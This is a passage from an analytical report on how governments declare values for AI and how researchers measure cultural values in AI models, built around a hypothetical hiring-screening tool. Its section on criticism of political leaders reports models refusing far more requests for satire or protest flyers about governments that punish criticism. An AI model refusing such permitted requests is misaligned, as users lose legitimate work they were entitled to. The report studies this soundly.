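China's rules on AI companions and other human-like services followed in July 2026. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* says the country's earlier regulations focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection, while the new ones address concerns about emotional dependence and manipulation, especially among children and older people. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the draft is based on "people-centered development". According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the final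 rules are still meant to protect national security and the public interest as well as individuals' rights.

Wa Nkongolo calls the Chinese approach "controlled care", meaning that the state protects consumers from harmful algorithms while keeping ideological control. This description fits the Chinese regulations better than the common view that they are only about censorship. For example, a ban on discriminating against people from a particular province could help a job applicant a great deal, whatever the government's other reasons for regulating AI.

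### The American order on ideological neutrality

The US federal government has no general AI law like the EU's. Its clearest recent statement about values in AI is the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", says a model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

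The order does not restrict what private employers buy. It would cover the screening tool only if a federal agency bought it, and then only because the company built it on a rented language model. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so an applicant rejected by the agency could not rely on it. Anti-discrimination law would still apply.

In December, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It restates the second principle without the words "such as DEI". Vendors must provide their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, resources for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more information can ask about the model's built-in instructions, its bias test scores, or any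 changes the vendor made to comply with another country's regulations. A company that adjusted its tool for the EU might therefore have to disclose this to a US agency, although the guidance does not forbid such adjustments.

Agencies decide whether a model complies and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. They rely heavily on information from the vendor, and Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

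By autumn 2026, agencies were applying the order differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had proposed contract terms that included the two principles. Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia seriously objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version the agency issued in late September drops most references to "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), but the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time.

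The Pentagon kept both principles. Its memo of 20 October 2026 gives purchasing staff standard contract wording and calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A vendor that sells one model to civilian and military agencies may therefore have to meet two versions of the same policy.

### What counts as neutral

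The order's definition of DEI covers discrimination by race or sex and distortion of facts about either, which most people would oppose. It also covers the "incorporation of concepts like" systemic racism and unconscious bias. A recruiter at a federal agency might ask an AI assistant why interviewers rated two similar applicants differently. Unconscious bias is one possible explanation, though psychologists disagree about how much it affects behaviour. The truth-seeking principle seems to support mentioning it and explaining the uncertainty, but an official could regard that answer as ideological.

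Testing still requires judgement. Vought's guidance suggests that vendors report how a model responds to pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester could ask for the best case for racial quotas in hiring, then for the best case against them, and compare the two answers. This is a sensible test of even-handedness because reasonable people disagree about quotas. A pair of prompts about whether vaccines cause autism would be a poor test, because a truthful model should not treat the two answers as equally good. Someone has to decide which kind of question each pair contains, and their politics may influence that decision.

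Trump's remarks made clear which views the administration had in mind. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from dogmas such as DEI would mean in practice, since it surely cannot require algorithms to favour discrimination.

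Defenders of the order have a good reason to prefer neutrality to a list of social aims. A government agency serves people of every political view, and they cannot easily get its services elsewhere. If a developer builds its own idea of social justice into a model, officials may end up applying a policy that no voter or legislature approved. The order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because its makers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. A user who asked for a historical picture and got an inaccurate one had grounds for complaint, whatever their views on diversity.

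They can also point to evidence that current models are not neutral. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. The analysis found that one leading model gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them, while another gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time, presented both sides 47% of the time, and never presented only the right-leaning side. Classifying arguments as left-leaning is also a judgement, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss on that basis.

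Neutrality can be a useful aim even if nobody can define it completely, just as people often agree that a referee favoured one team without agreeing about every foul. The difficulty is greatest when the organisation that decides what is neutral has a political interest in the result, as any elected government does.

The order partly avoids the problem by allowing developers to build in ideological judgements as long as the user can readily see them. The company could instruct its tool to ignore career gaps spent caring for relatives, and tell recruiters it had done so. An official might still object, but the company would have a reasonable defence. This is closer to a disclosure rule than a neutrality rule, and probably easier to enforce. It also centres on the user, because the company has to reveal the instruction to the recruiter but not to the applicant.

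### Japan and South Korea

Japan's *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* base their vision of society on dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Under them, AI should not infringe fundamental rights under the constitution or international standards. The principles also warn against overdependence on AI and call for people to judge for themselves how to use it, so "human-centric" covers how people live with AI as well as what it may do to them.

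Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 emphasizes growth more. Its stated purpose is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies responsible, but the Act sets no fines. If the company sold its screening tool to an employer in Osaka, Japan's privacy and employment laws would apply, but the company would largely have to decide for itself how to apply the principle of dignity to a career gap.

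South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers job applicants more explicitly. It aims to protect people's rights and dignity, raise their quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. It distinguishes users from "affected persons", whose lives, safety or fundamental rights a system significantly affects. It also classes AI that makes important judgements in hiring as "high-impact". Affected persons should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible.

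The Korean law therefore distinguishes between the recruiter and the applicant, a difference that the term "human-centric" obscures. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would matter much less to a large vendor than losing access to the market. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

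### India and the African Union

India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics and information technology ministry published in November 2025, set out seven principles called "sutras". One is "People First", which covers human-centric design, human oversight and human empowerment. Another is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all else being equal. European legislators also balance innovation against protection, but the AI Act contains no general preference for innovation.

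The guidelines propose no new AI law for now. They rely on existing laws and regulators, and call for risk assessments that use evidence of harm in India rather than categories from abroad. For a screening tool, this might mean checking whether surnames or home districts reveal caste, a check that a test from Europe or America would probably leave out.

The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2024. It describes its approach as people-centred, inclusive and focused on development. The strategy includes human rights and dignity, but also gives a good deal of attention to whether Africans can build AI themselves, with data that represents them and in languages they speak. By this standard, a tool that treated every applicant lawfully could still serve people badly if it worked only in English and French.

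According to Wa Nkongolo, the African Union emphasises digital sovereignty, economic empowerment and data justice, and South Africa's draft AI policy follows that direction. One harm this approach aims to prevent is foreign companies taking data from African countries and leaving little of the benefit there. The African Union's strategy leaves member states to write and enforce their own laws, so Kenya and Senegal could choose differently when attracting a foreign vendor conflicts with keeping control of applicants' data.

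### Declared values and shared words

A government's declared values are not necessarily those of its people. When the US presidency changed hands, federal AI policy changed much faster than the population's values could have. Brookings points out that Trump's view of equity in AI is the inverse of the previous administration's, which stressed accountability for unlawful discrimination. In China, the Communist Party chose the core socialist values without a competitive election, so the list is evidence of what the Party wants to promote. Many Chinese people may share those values, but only evidence about the people themselves can establish how many do.

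A company cannot learn from a statute how applicants in Germany, Japan or the United States want it to treat them. Elected governments do have a better claim than unelected ones to speak for their populations, and a law that has survived several elections probably reflects widely held values.

Rules with similar wording can also impose different duties. The American order requires models to be accurate and objective, and the Chinese Measures require providers to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data. An American agency may ask whether a model has favoured DEI, while a Chinese tester checks for answers that harm the nation's image. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other. An American vendor whose model fails might lose a government customer, while a Chinese provider might have to suspend its service.

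In the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for a "people-centered approach" that increases the well-being of humanity "on the premise of ensuring social security". "Social security" here means the security of society, not pensions, and increasing well-being is conditional on it. The EU's Charter also allows governments to limit rights for public safety, but they have to justify each limit, and a court can reject the justification. Applicants in Munich and Shanghai could both read that the law respects their dignity, but only the one in Munich could ask an independent constitutional court to strike down a law that did not.

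## How far values differ, among people and in AI models

For more than forty years, survey teams have asked people in dozens of countries the same questions about their values, and researchers now put many of those questions to AI models too. A company that sells a screening tool in Germany, Japan and the United States could use the surveys to gauge how differently applicants in those countries may see work and fairness, and the model tests to gauge which views the model it rents is likely to favour.

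### Surveys of people

In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out ten basic values that people in very different societies recognise: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence here means caring about the people one knows, and universalism means caring about everyone and about nature.

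Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Achievement lies roughly opposite benevolence, for example, so an employer who marks down an applicant for a career gap spent caring for a parent is putting achievement above benevolence. People rank the values differently. To measure this, one of Schwartz's questionnaires has respondents read descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone who wants to be rich, and rate how much each one resembles them. Some respondents give everything a high rating, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating before comparing people.

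Value rankings are surprisingly similar across countries. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared teachers in 56 countries and students in 54. In most countries, benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. Teachers and students are not a cross-section of any country, but broader samples from 13 countries gave much the same order.

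The World Values Survey also asks about more specific opinions, such as whether abortion is ever justifiable. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024), national teams have interviewed random samples of adults in nearly 100 countries since 1981, using largely the same questionnaire everywhere. The seventh wave, which most tests of AI models use, covered 66 countries.

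A questionnaire's meaning can change in translation. Kazemi and colleagues asked native speakers to compare several translations with the English version. One question in English is whether children suffer when their mother works for pay, but in Vietnamese it is whether they suffer when she spends too much time working. More people will probably agree with the Vietnamese wording, whatever they think of working mothers, so part of an apparent difference between Vietnam and another country may come from the translation.

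The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel mapped the world's cultures using ten of the survey's questions, on subjects including trust, God, national pride, abortion and respect for authority. A statistical method finds the combinations of answers on which countries differ most, and these become the map's two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. Japan is among the most secular countries on the map, while the United States is more traditional than most rich countries.

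### Differences within countries and between them

Each dot on the map marks a country's average and hides the differences among its people. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, analysed three large datasets, including World Values Survey answers from nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter, and for most values, people within a country differed far more than country averages did.

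Suppose that a tenth of the variation in how much people value tradition lies between countries and nine-tenths lies within them. The standard deviation of the countries' averages is then √(0.1/0.9), or one-third, of the standard deviation among people in one country. If answers follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each of two countries a typical distance apart, the person from the less traditional country will be the more traditional of the two about 37% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries were identical. A company that guessed an applicant's values from their nationality would therefore do only a little better than chance.

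Countries can differ much more in particular opinions than in basic values. *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (Pew Research Center, 2020) reports that 94% of Swedes surveyed said society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% of Nigerians. Most people in both countries may rank benevolence highly, but recruiters in Stockholm and Lagos could react very differently to an application that mentions volunteering for a gay rights group.

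Attitudes to AI also vary by region. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This is weak evidence about values, because two people who care equally about fairness may disagree about whether AI will make hiring fairer. Ipsos's online panels in poorer countries also tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population. The survey therefore does not show that applicants in Mexico would mind an unexplained rejection less than applicants in Germany.

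### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to compare moral judgements about AI is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported nearly 40 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a car's brakes had failed and the visitor had to choose who would die. For example, the car might kill three elderly pedestrians if it stayed on course, or a child inside the car if it swerved into a barrier. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many characters were at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were people or pets.

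The researchers calculated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so visitors choosing between them spared the young about three times in four. The preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer were about as strong.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contained the United States and much of Europe, including Germany. The Eastern one contained Japan and many other Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and the Southern one consisted mainly of Latin America, along with France and some places with French ties. The preference for the young was noticeably weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern countries also had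 a stronger preference for saving women and a weaker one for saving people over pets. The clusters mostly favoured the same side of each choice but differed in how strongly they favoured it.

The visitors were volunteers, and most were young, male and college-educated, so their answers may not represent their countries. The scenarios are also unlike real driving, because a car cannot determine with certainty who will die or which pedestrian is a doctor.

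A more serious objection is that visitors could not say that the car should ignore age or sex. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added the option of treating people equally, in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, most respondents chose it. The original experiment therefore shows whom people favor when they must discriminate, and it may well show real differences between countries in those preferences, but it is poor evidence that people want cars to discriminate at all.

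### Fairness categories in India

Researchers can also miss a difference because they never ask about it. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan, Erin Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 experts on Indian society and technology and studied how Indian organisations were using AI. They concluded that standard fairness tests rest on assumptions that hold much better in the United States than in India.

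American tests for bias usually compare people by race and sex, but in India caste, religion and class also matter a great deal. Engineers often assume that one phone belongs to one person, whereas many Indian women share a phone with their family, so its records mix several people's behaviour. About half of India's population had no internet access at the time, so many poor and rural people were missing from the data entirely and a test for bias would not cover them.

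Sambasivan and colleagues also doubted that people wronged by an AI system would have any practical way to complain, so they warned that adjusting a model's fairness measures to India could be superficial if nothing else changed. Interviews with experts can reveal that a test checks for the wrong problems, but not how common each problem is.

Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, add that cultures may weigh mistakes differently. Some may care more about false positives and others about false negatives, and some may care more about the worst case than the average one. In the formula for a screening tool's cut-off, the weights given to a wasted interview and a missed applicant would then vary between countries, even if the applicants were equally good.

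### Putting the questions to a model

The usual test of a model's values borrows these surveys. A researcher gives the model a question and its answer scale, tells it to reply with a number only, and repeats this several times. The researcher then compares the model's average answers with each country's. One common measure is the distance

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *c*₂)² + …],

where *m*₁ is the model's answer to the first question and *c*₁ is the country's average. Another is correlation, which measures whether the model scores high on the same questions as the country does.

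The two measures can give different results. Suppose a country's averages on three questions are 5, 4 and 6 out of 10, and a model answers 5, 1 and 9. The correlation is perfect because the answers rise and fall together, but the model's answers differ from the country's averages by three points on two of the questions.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, combined questions from the World Values Survey and Pew into a test of language models called GlobalOpinionQA. As Kazemi and colleagues summarise it, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the model was asked to take a particular country's perspective, its answers moved closer to those of people there, but could reflect harmful stereotypes.

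Kazemi and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in 21 pairs of countries and languages, using 94 questions. A language's share of the world's websites accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy, but only 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it was off by at least half of the true value. This rule is odd because it allows larger errors when the true value is higher. A reply of 6 was wrong if the country's average was 4, but not if it was 8. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

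### How close Claude's answers are to each country's

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reports a more recent and more detailed test. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. Pourdavood put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet 4, five times each, and compared the usable answers with data from 90 countries. The correlation was highest with Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and lowest with Myanmar (0.34), Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a similar profile.

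The broad pattern is clear, but the exact order of countries is uncertain. With only 52 usable questions, the likely range is 0.77 to 0.92 for Germany and 0.63 to 0.86 for the United States. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't reliably show that Claude's values are closer to Germany's than to those of the United States. Pourdavood also deliberately chose questions that divide countries, such as those on homosexuality and religion. A test on less divisive subjects would probably have made Claude look closer to every country.

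On most of the questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average. Pourdavood takes this to mean that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. That is true of the averages, but comparing one respondent with many averages almost guarantees some such results. If a Swede rates homosexuality 10 out of 10, meaning always justifiable, that answer is beyond every country's average because no country is unanimous, though millions of people may agree with it.

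Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice. Claude had to advise a father from a traditional family whose son had just come out, rather than rate homosexuality. In some versions the father began by saying he was writing from one of 12 countries, such as Egypt, Japan or Sweden. Claude changed its tone a little, but the position behind its advice stayed practically the same. Claude Sonnet 4 scored its own advice, which could have introduced errors, although a human who checked 40 of the scores mostly agreed with them. One sentence about a country is a weak cue, so a user who described their family's beliefs at length might have received different advice.

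*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 840 responses covering ten countries. It varied the language of the request separately from the country named in it, because a model might react to either. The answers leaned towards individualism overall, but those for Japan leaned the other way, which would not happen if the models merely repeated Western opinions. One possible explanation is that the models exaggerate what their training data contain about Japan. A Japanese applicant could then get answers based on a stereotype, while a Nigerian applicant gets answers that default to American values.

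Researchers can also instruct a model to answer as a typical person from a given country. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the answers for different countries were similar to one another, near the middle of almost every scale, and far from the survey data. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) covered 12 countries and included Llama 3.1 70B both before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. It concluded that post-training erases differences between the simulated cultures. If so, a company could not learn what applicants in Osaka want by asking a model to answer as one.

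### Which countries models mention

Another kind of test doesn't specify a country and records which one the model chooses. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. With each question, they instructed the model to be brief and choose the place itself. They tested eight models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R (August 2024), DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Qwen3-Next 80B.

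Most answers were about a country where people speak the language of the question. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, Japan and the United States came up most often. Five models mentioned Japan most, two mentioned the United States most, and Gemini mentioned both equally often. Llama named Japan 2,701 times and the United States 1,074 times. The ranking also varied by subject. The United States led on economics and geography, while Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history.

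To find out where this tilt comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared other models before and after instruction training, in English only. They measured how evenly the mentions were spread across countries, on a scale from 0 (every answer names the same country) to 1 (perfectly even). After instruction training, the score fell for seven of the eight models in the main comparison. Mistral 7B's score fell from 0.81 to 0.63 even though the model named more countries, because a few countries took a larger share of the mentions. In a separate family of models, OLMo, most of the change came when the developers trained the model on example answers. The comparison is imperfect because a model without instruction training cannot answer a question, so the researchers gave it a sentence to complete.

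A model can also name a country without sharing its values. A model that picks Japan for a question about traditional dances is not endorsing Japanese values, and its choice may not be unusual among people. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and models had to pick a successful country and write about it. People chose an Asian country 47% of the time, and the models exaggerated this preference, choosing one between 57% and 100% of the time.

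Other tests have found that AI models lean towards English-speaking countries. *DiSCo* (2026) made six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, choose among 12 cultures. They picked the United Kingdom 18% of the time and the United States 17%, compared with about 8% each if the choices were evenly spread. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 models on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the international phone code. The models often defaulted to the American answer, most of all on government and language, but rarely on leisure and culture.

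These results are compatible with the ones about Japan, because models seem to default to Japan when a question concerns customs and to the United States when it concerns institutions. The American default is more worrying for a screening tool. If a model assumes American rules about what an employer may ask an applicant, it could give a recruiter in Munich unlawful advice.

### Answers in different languages

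Surveys may not reflect what happens in ordinary use, so some researchers study real conversations. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people use most with Claude.

For each conversation, Claude itself labelled which of 339 values its reply expressed. The researchers then reduced the list to four scales, based on which values tended to occur together. One scale runs from warmth, such as encouraging the user, to rigour, such as checking facts and questioning assumptions. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was also most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. These differences remained after the researchers allowed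 for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is. The same could happen to two applicants who ask a chatbot whether their CV is strong enough for a job.

The effect is modest. The Decoder points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations. It also notes that a Claude model assigned the labels, so a bias in how the model reads Hindi could be mistaken for a bias in how it writes Hindi. Anthropic tested for this but could not rule it out. Anthropic also does not know why the languages differ or how much they should. Polite Hindi may be warmer than polite Russian, in which case equally warm replies would suit one group of users badly.

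Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, notes that Anthropic uses "values" only for what Claude's behaviour reflects, without implying that Claude holds any values. This avoids Pitt's objection that an artefact cannot endorse anything, since a reply can reflect caution whether or not anyone or anything endorses caution.

Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports a similar result from a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Answers focused more on relationships and context when requests were in Chinese, and were more individualistic and analytical when requests were in English. Together with Anthropic's figures, this is fairly good evidence that the language of a request affects the values in the reply. A multinational employer whose recruiters write to the same tool in their own languages may therefore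 be applying slightly different criteria in each office.

### Criticism of political leaders

A model's refusals can also reveal a value judgement. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested in March 2026 whether ten models were less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and 3 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and V3.2, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The Board is an independent body that reviews decisions by Meta, which made Llama 4 Maverick.

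Five of the places in the study (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against some political criticism, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) do not. For each place, the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They made seven requests about each target, including ones for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, and repeated every request five times. They planned to collect 14,000 responses but lost 476 to technical failures.

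On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned the Thai law against insulting the monarch. The researchers sent their requests in English from Australia, where that law does not apply.

When the researchers asked for opinions instead, the models refused about equally often for both groups. Their opinions were more favourable to the permissive governments, but the models were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, usually because protest there is dangerous. That advice might be sensible for someone in Phnom Penh. Caution about the user's safety could therefore explain some of the refusals too, but not a refusal to write a limerick for someone in Sydney.

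The Board does not claim to know the cause, which could be the training data, deliberate restrictions or both. The comparison covers only ten places, so the difference could also reflect something else the restrictive countries have in common. Still, the gap is large, and it appears in how models responded to requests, which makes it harder to dismiss than differences in answers on a ten-point scale.

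### How far the results depend on the test

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the results of survey tests of models often reflect how the test is designed. They put 180 questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and changed only the format. They reversed the answer scale, which ran from "very important" to "not at all important", and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the answer.

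Such changes should make no difference, but they often shifted a model's average answer by more than the typical difference between countries. That difference is small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the 0.333 step between adjacent answers on the four-answer questions. A model that moved one step on a third of the questions would therefore shift its average by about the same amount.

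Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they forced the model to choose between saving people in one country and people in another, as the original researchers had, they too found a ranking of countries. When they added "no preference" as an answer, GPT-4o chose it every time. Bigman and Gray had found much the same in people when participants could avoid the Moral Machine's forced choices.

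Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure the problem. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral 7B and several Chinese ones, and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (*s* + *w*) / *b*.

The ratio (*s* + *w*)/*b* compares the noise in models' answers with the differences between models. *s* is how much the answer varies when the researcher repeats the same question, *w* is how much it varies with the wording of the instructions, and *b* is how much the models differ from one another. If *s* is 0.3, *w* is 0.9 and *b* is 1, the ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the difference the researcher is trying to measure. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral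 to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

This is a good reason to distrust any ranking of models, or any claim that a particular model shares one country's values, such as Denmark's. It casts much less doubt on the finding that models lean the same way. The ratio compares noise with the differences *between models*, so if every model shared the same Western tilt, *b* would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large, however obvious the tilt. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map, including four Chinese ones, landed in its self-expression half, which contains most rich Western countries.

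The results for the Chinese models suggest that, on the subjects in the World Values Survey, a model's country of origin matters less than what nearly all developers have in common, such as their use of large amounts of English text. Most of the models Nguyen and Ahmad tested were small or old, though, and newer Chinese models may differ. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, describes a study that found models tend to adopt the views of the companies and countries that build them. That may still be true of political subjects on which a government has a position.

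Some critics think that no improvement in the wording would help. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, question the use of personality tests designed for humans on language models. A model that says it enjoys parties has never been to one, unlike most people who say so. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, draws on anthropology to argue that values arise from what people do together, so a number on a scale leaves out most of their meaning. The same movement of an eyelid can be a twitch or a wink, and only someone who knows the situation can tell which. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead use people's preferences between two answers.

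Schmer-Galunder's objection also applies to surveys of people, but few would conclude from it that the Swedish and Nigerian figures on homosexuality mean nothing. The objection is stronger when a model's survey answers are used to predict how it will treat somebody, because a model could rate fairness 10 out of 10 and still give carers low scores.

Khan and colleagues tested a situation closer to the screening company's. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping the content the same. They then asked the five models which version they preferred, using 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. For letters that stressed either long-term or short-term goals, the preferences depended heavily on whether the model had to explain its reasons before giving a rating, and on whether it was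 playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. An engineer might settle these details without much thought. Neither detail made a significant difference for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

The company would therefore learn very little about its own product from a published ranking of models by culture. It would learn more by running pairs of applications like these through the finished tool, with the exact instructions and scoring scale its customers use, and repeating the test whenever it changes the tool, the instructions or the scale.

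## How standards conflict when an application crosses a border

Besides testing its screening tool, the company has to know whether the tool is lawful in every country where it has customers. A simple test helps to tell whether following two countries' AI rules is impossible or only expensive, since people often call both cases a conflict.

### The overlap test

Each jurisdiction permits some versions of an application and forbids others. Let *A*₁ be the set of versions that one jurisdiction permits, *A*₂ the set that another permits, and so on. A single version can be lawful everywhere only if at least one version belongs to every set:

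*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ ≠ ∅.

In a hypothetical case, one country requires companies to keep an AI tool's logs, the records of whom it scored and how, for at least 180 days, and another country requires at least 365. A company that keeps every log for 365 days obeys both. If a third country orders companies to delete logs after 30 days, no retention period satisfies all three.

When rules set minimums and maximums for a single number, comparing countries two at a time will reveal any conflict. A common value exists if the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum, so any conflict must involve the countries that set those two limits. Other rules can conflict across three or more countries even when every pair is compatible. Suppose the tool can list applicants by score, alphabetically or at random, and each of three countries bans a different one of these methods. Any two countries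 still permit one method in common, but no method is lawful in all three. A company that checked its product only against each pair of markets would miss this conflict.

The sets should contain only versions that do their job, because a product can pass the test and still not be worth selling. For example, a tool that gave every applicant the same score would probably satisfy most discrimination laws, but no employer would buy it.

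Failing the test is also less serious than it sounds, because it only rules out using the same version in every market. If the 30-day rule covers only that country's residents, the company can comply with both rules by using two settings, deleting those residents' logs after 30 days and keeping everyone else's for 365. The rules contradict each other only when both cover the same case and neither has an exception that resolves the conflict. This might happen with the log of an applicant who lives in the country with the 30-day rule and applies for a job in the country with the 365-day rule.

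Laws that apply across borders make such cases more likely. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers and employers if someone uses the AI system's output in the EU, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Four kinds of conflict

| Kind of conflict | Invented example | Does a common version exist? |
|---|---|---|
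| One rule is stricter | Keep logs for 180 days; keep logs for 365 days | Yes, the stricter one |
| Duties contradict | Keep logs for 180 days; delete logs after 30 days | No |
| Same word, different tests | "Fair" means equal invitation rates; "fair" means equal error rates | Sometimes, depending on the applicants |
| One rule demands evidence that another restricts | Report results by religion; do not record religion | Only if other evidence will do |

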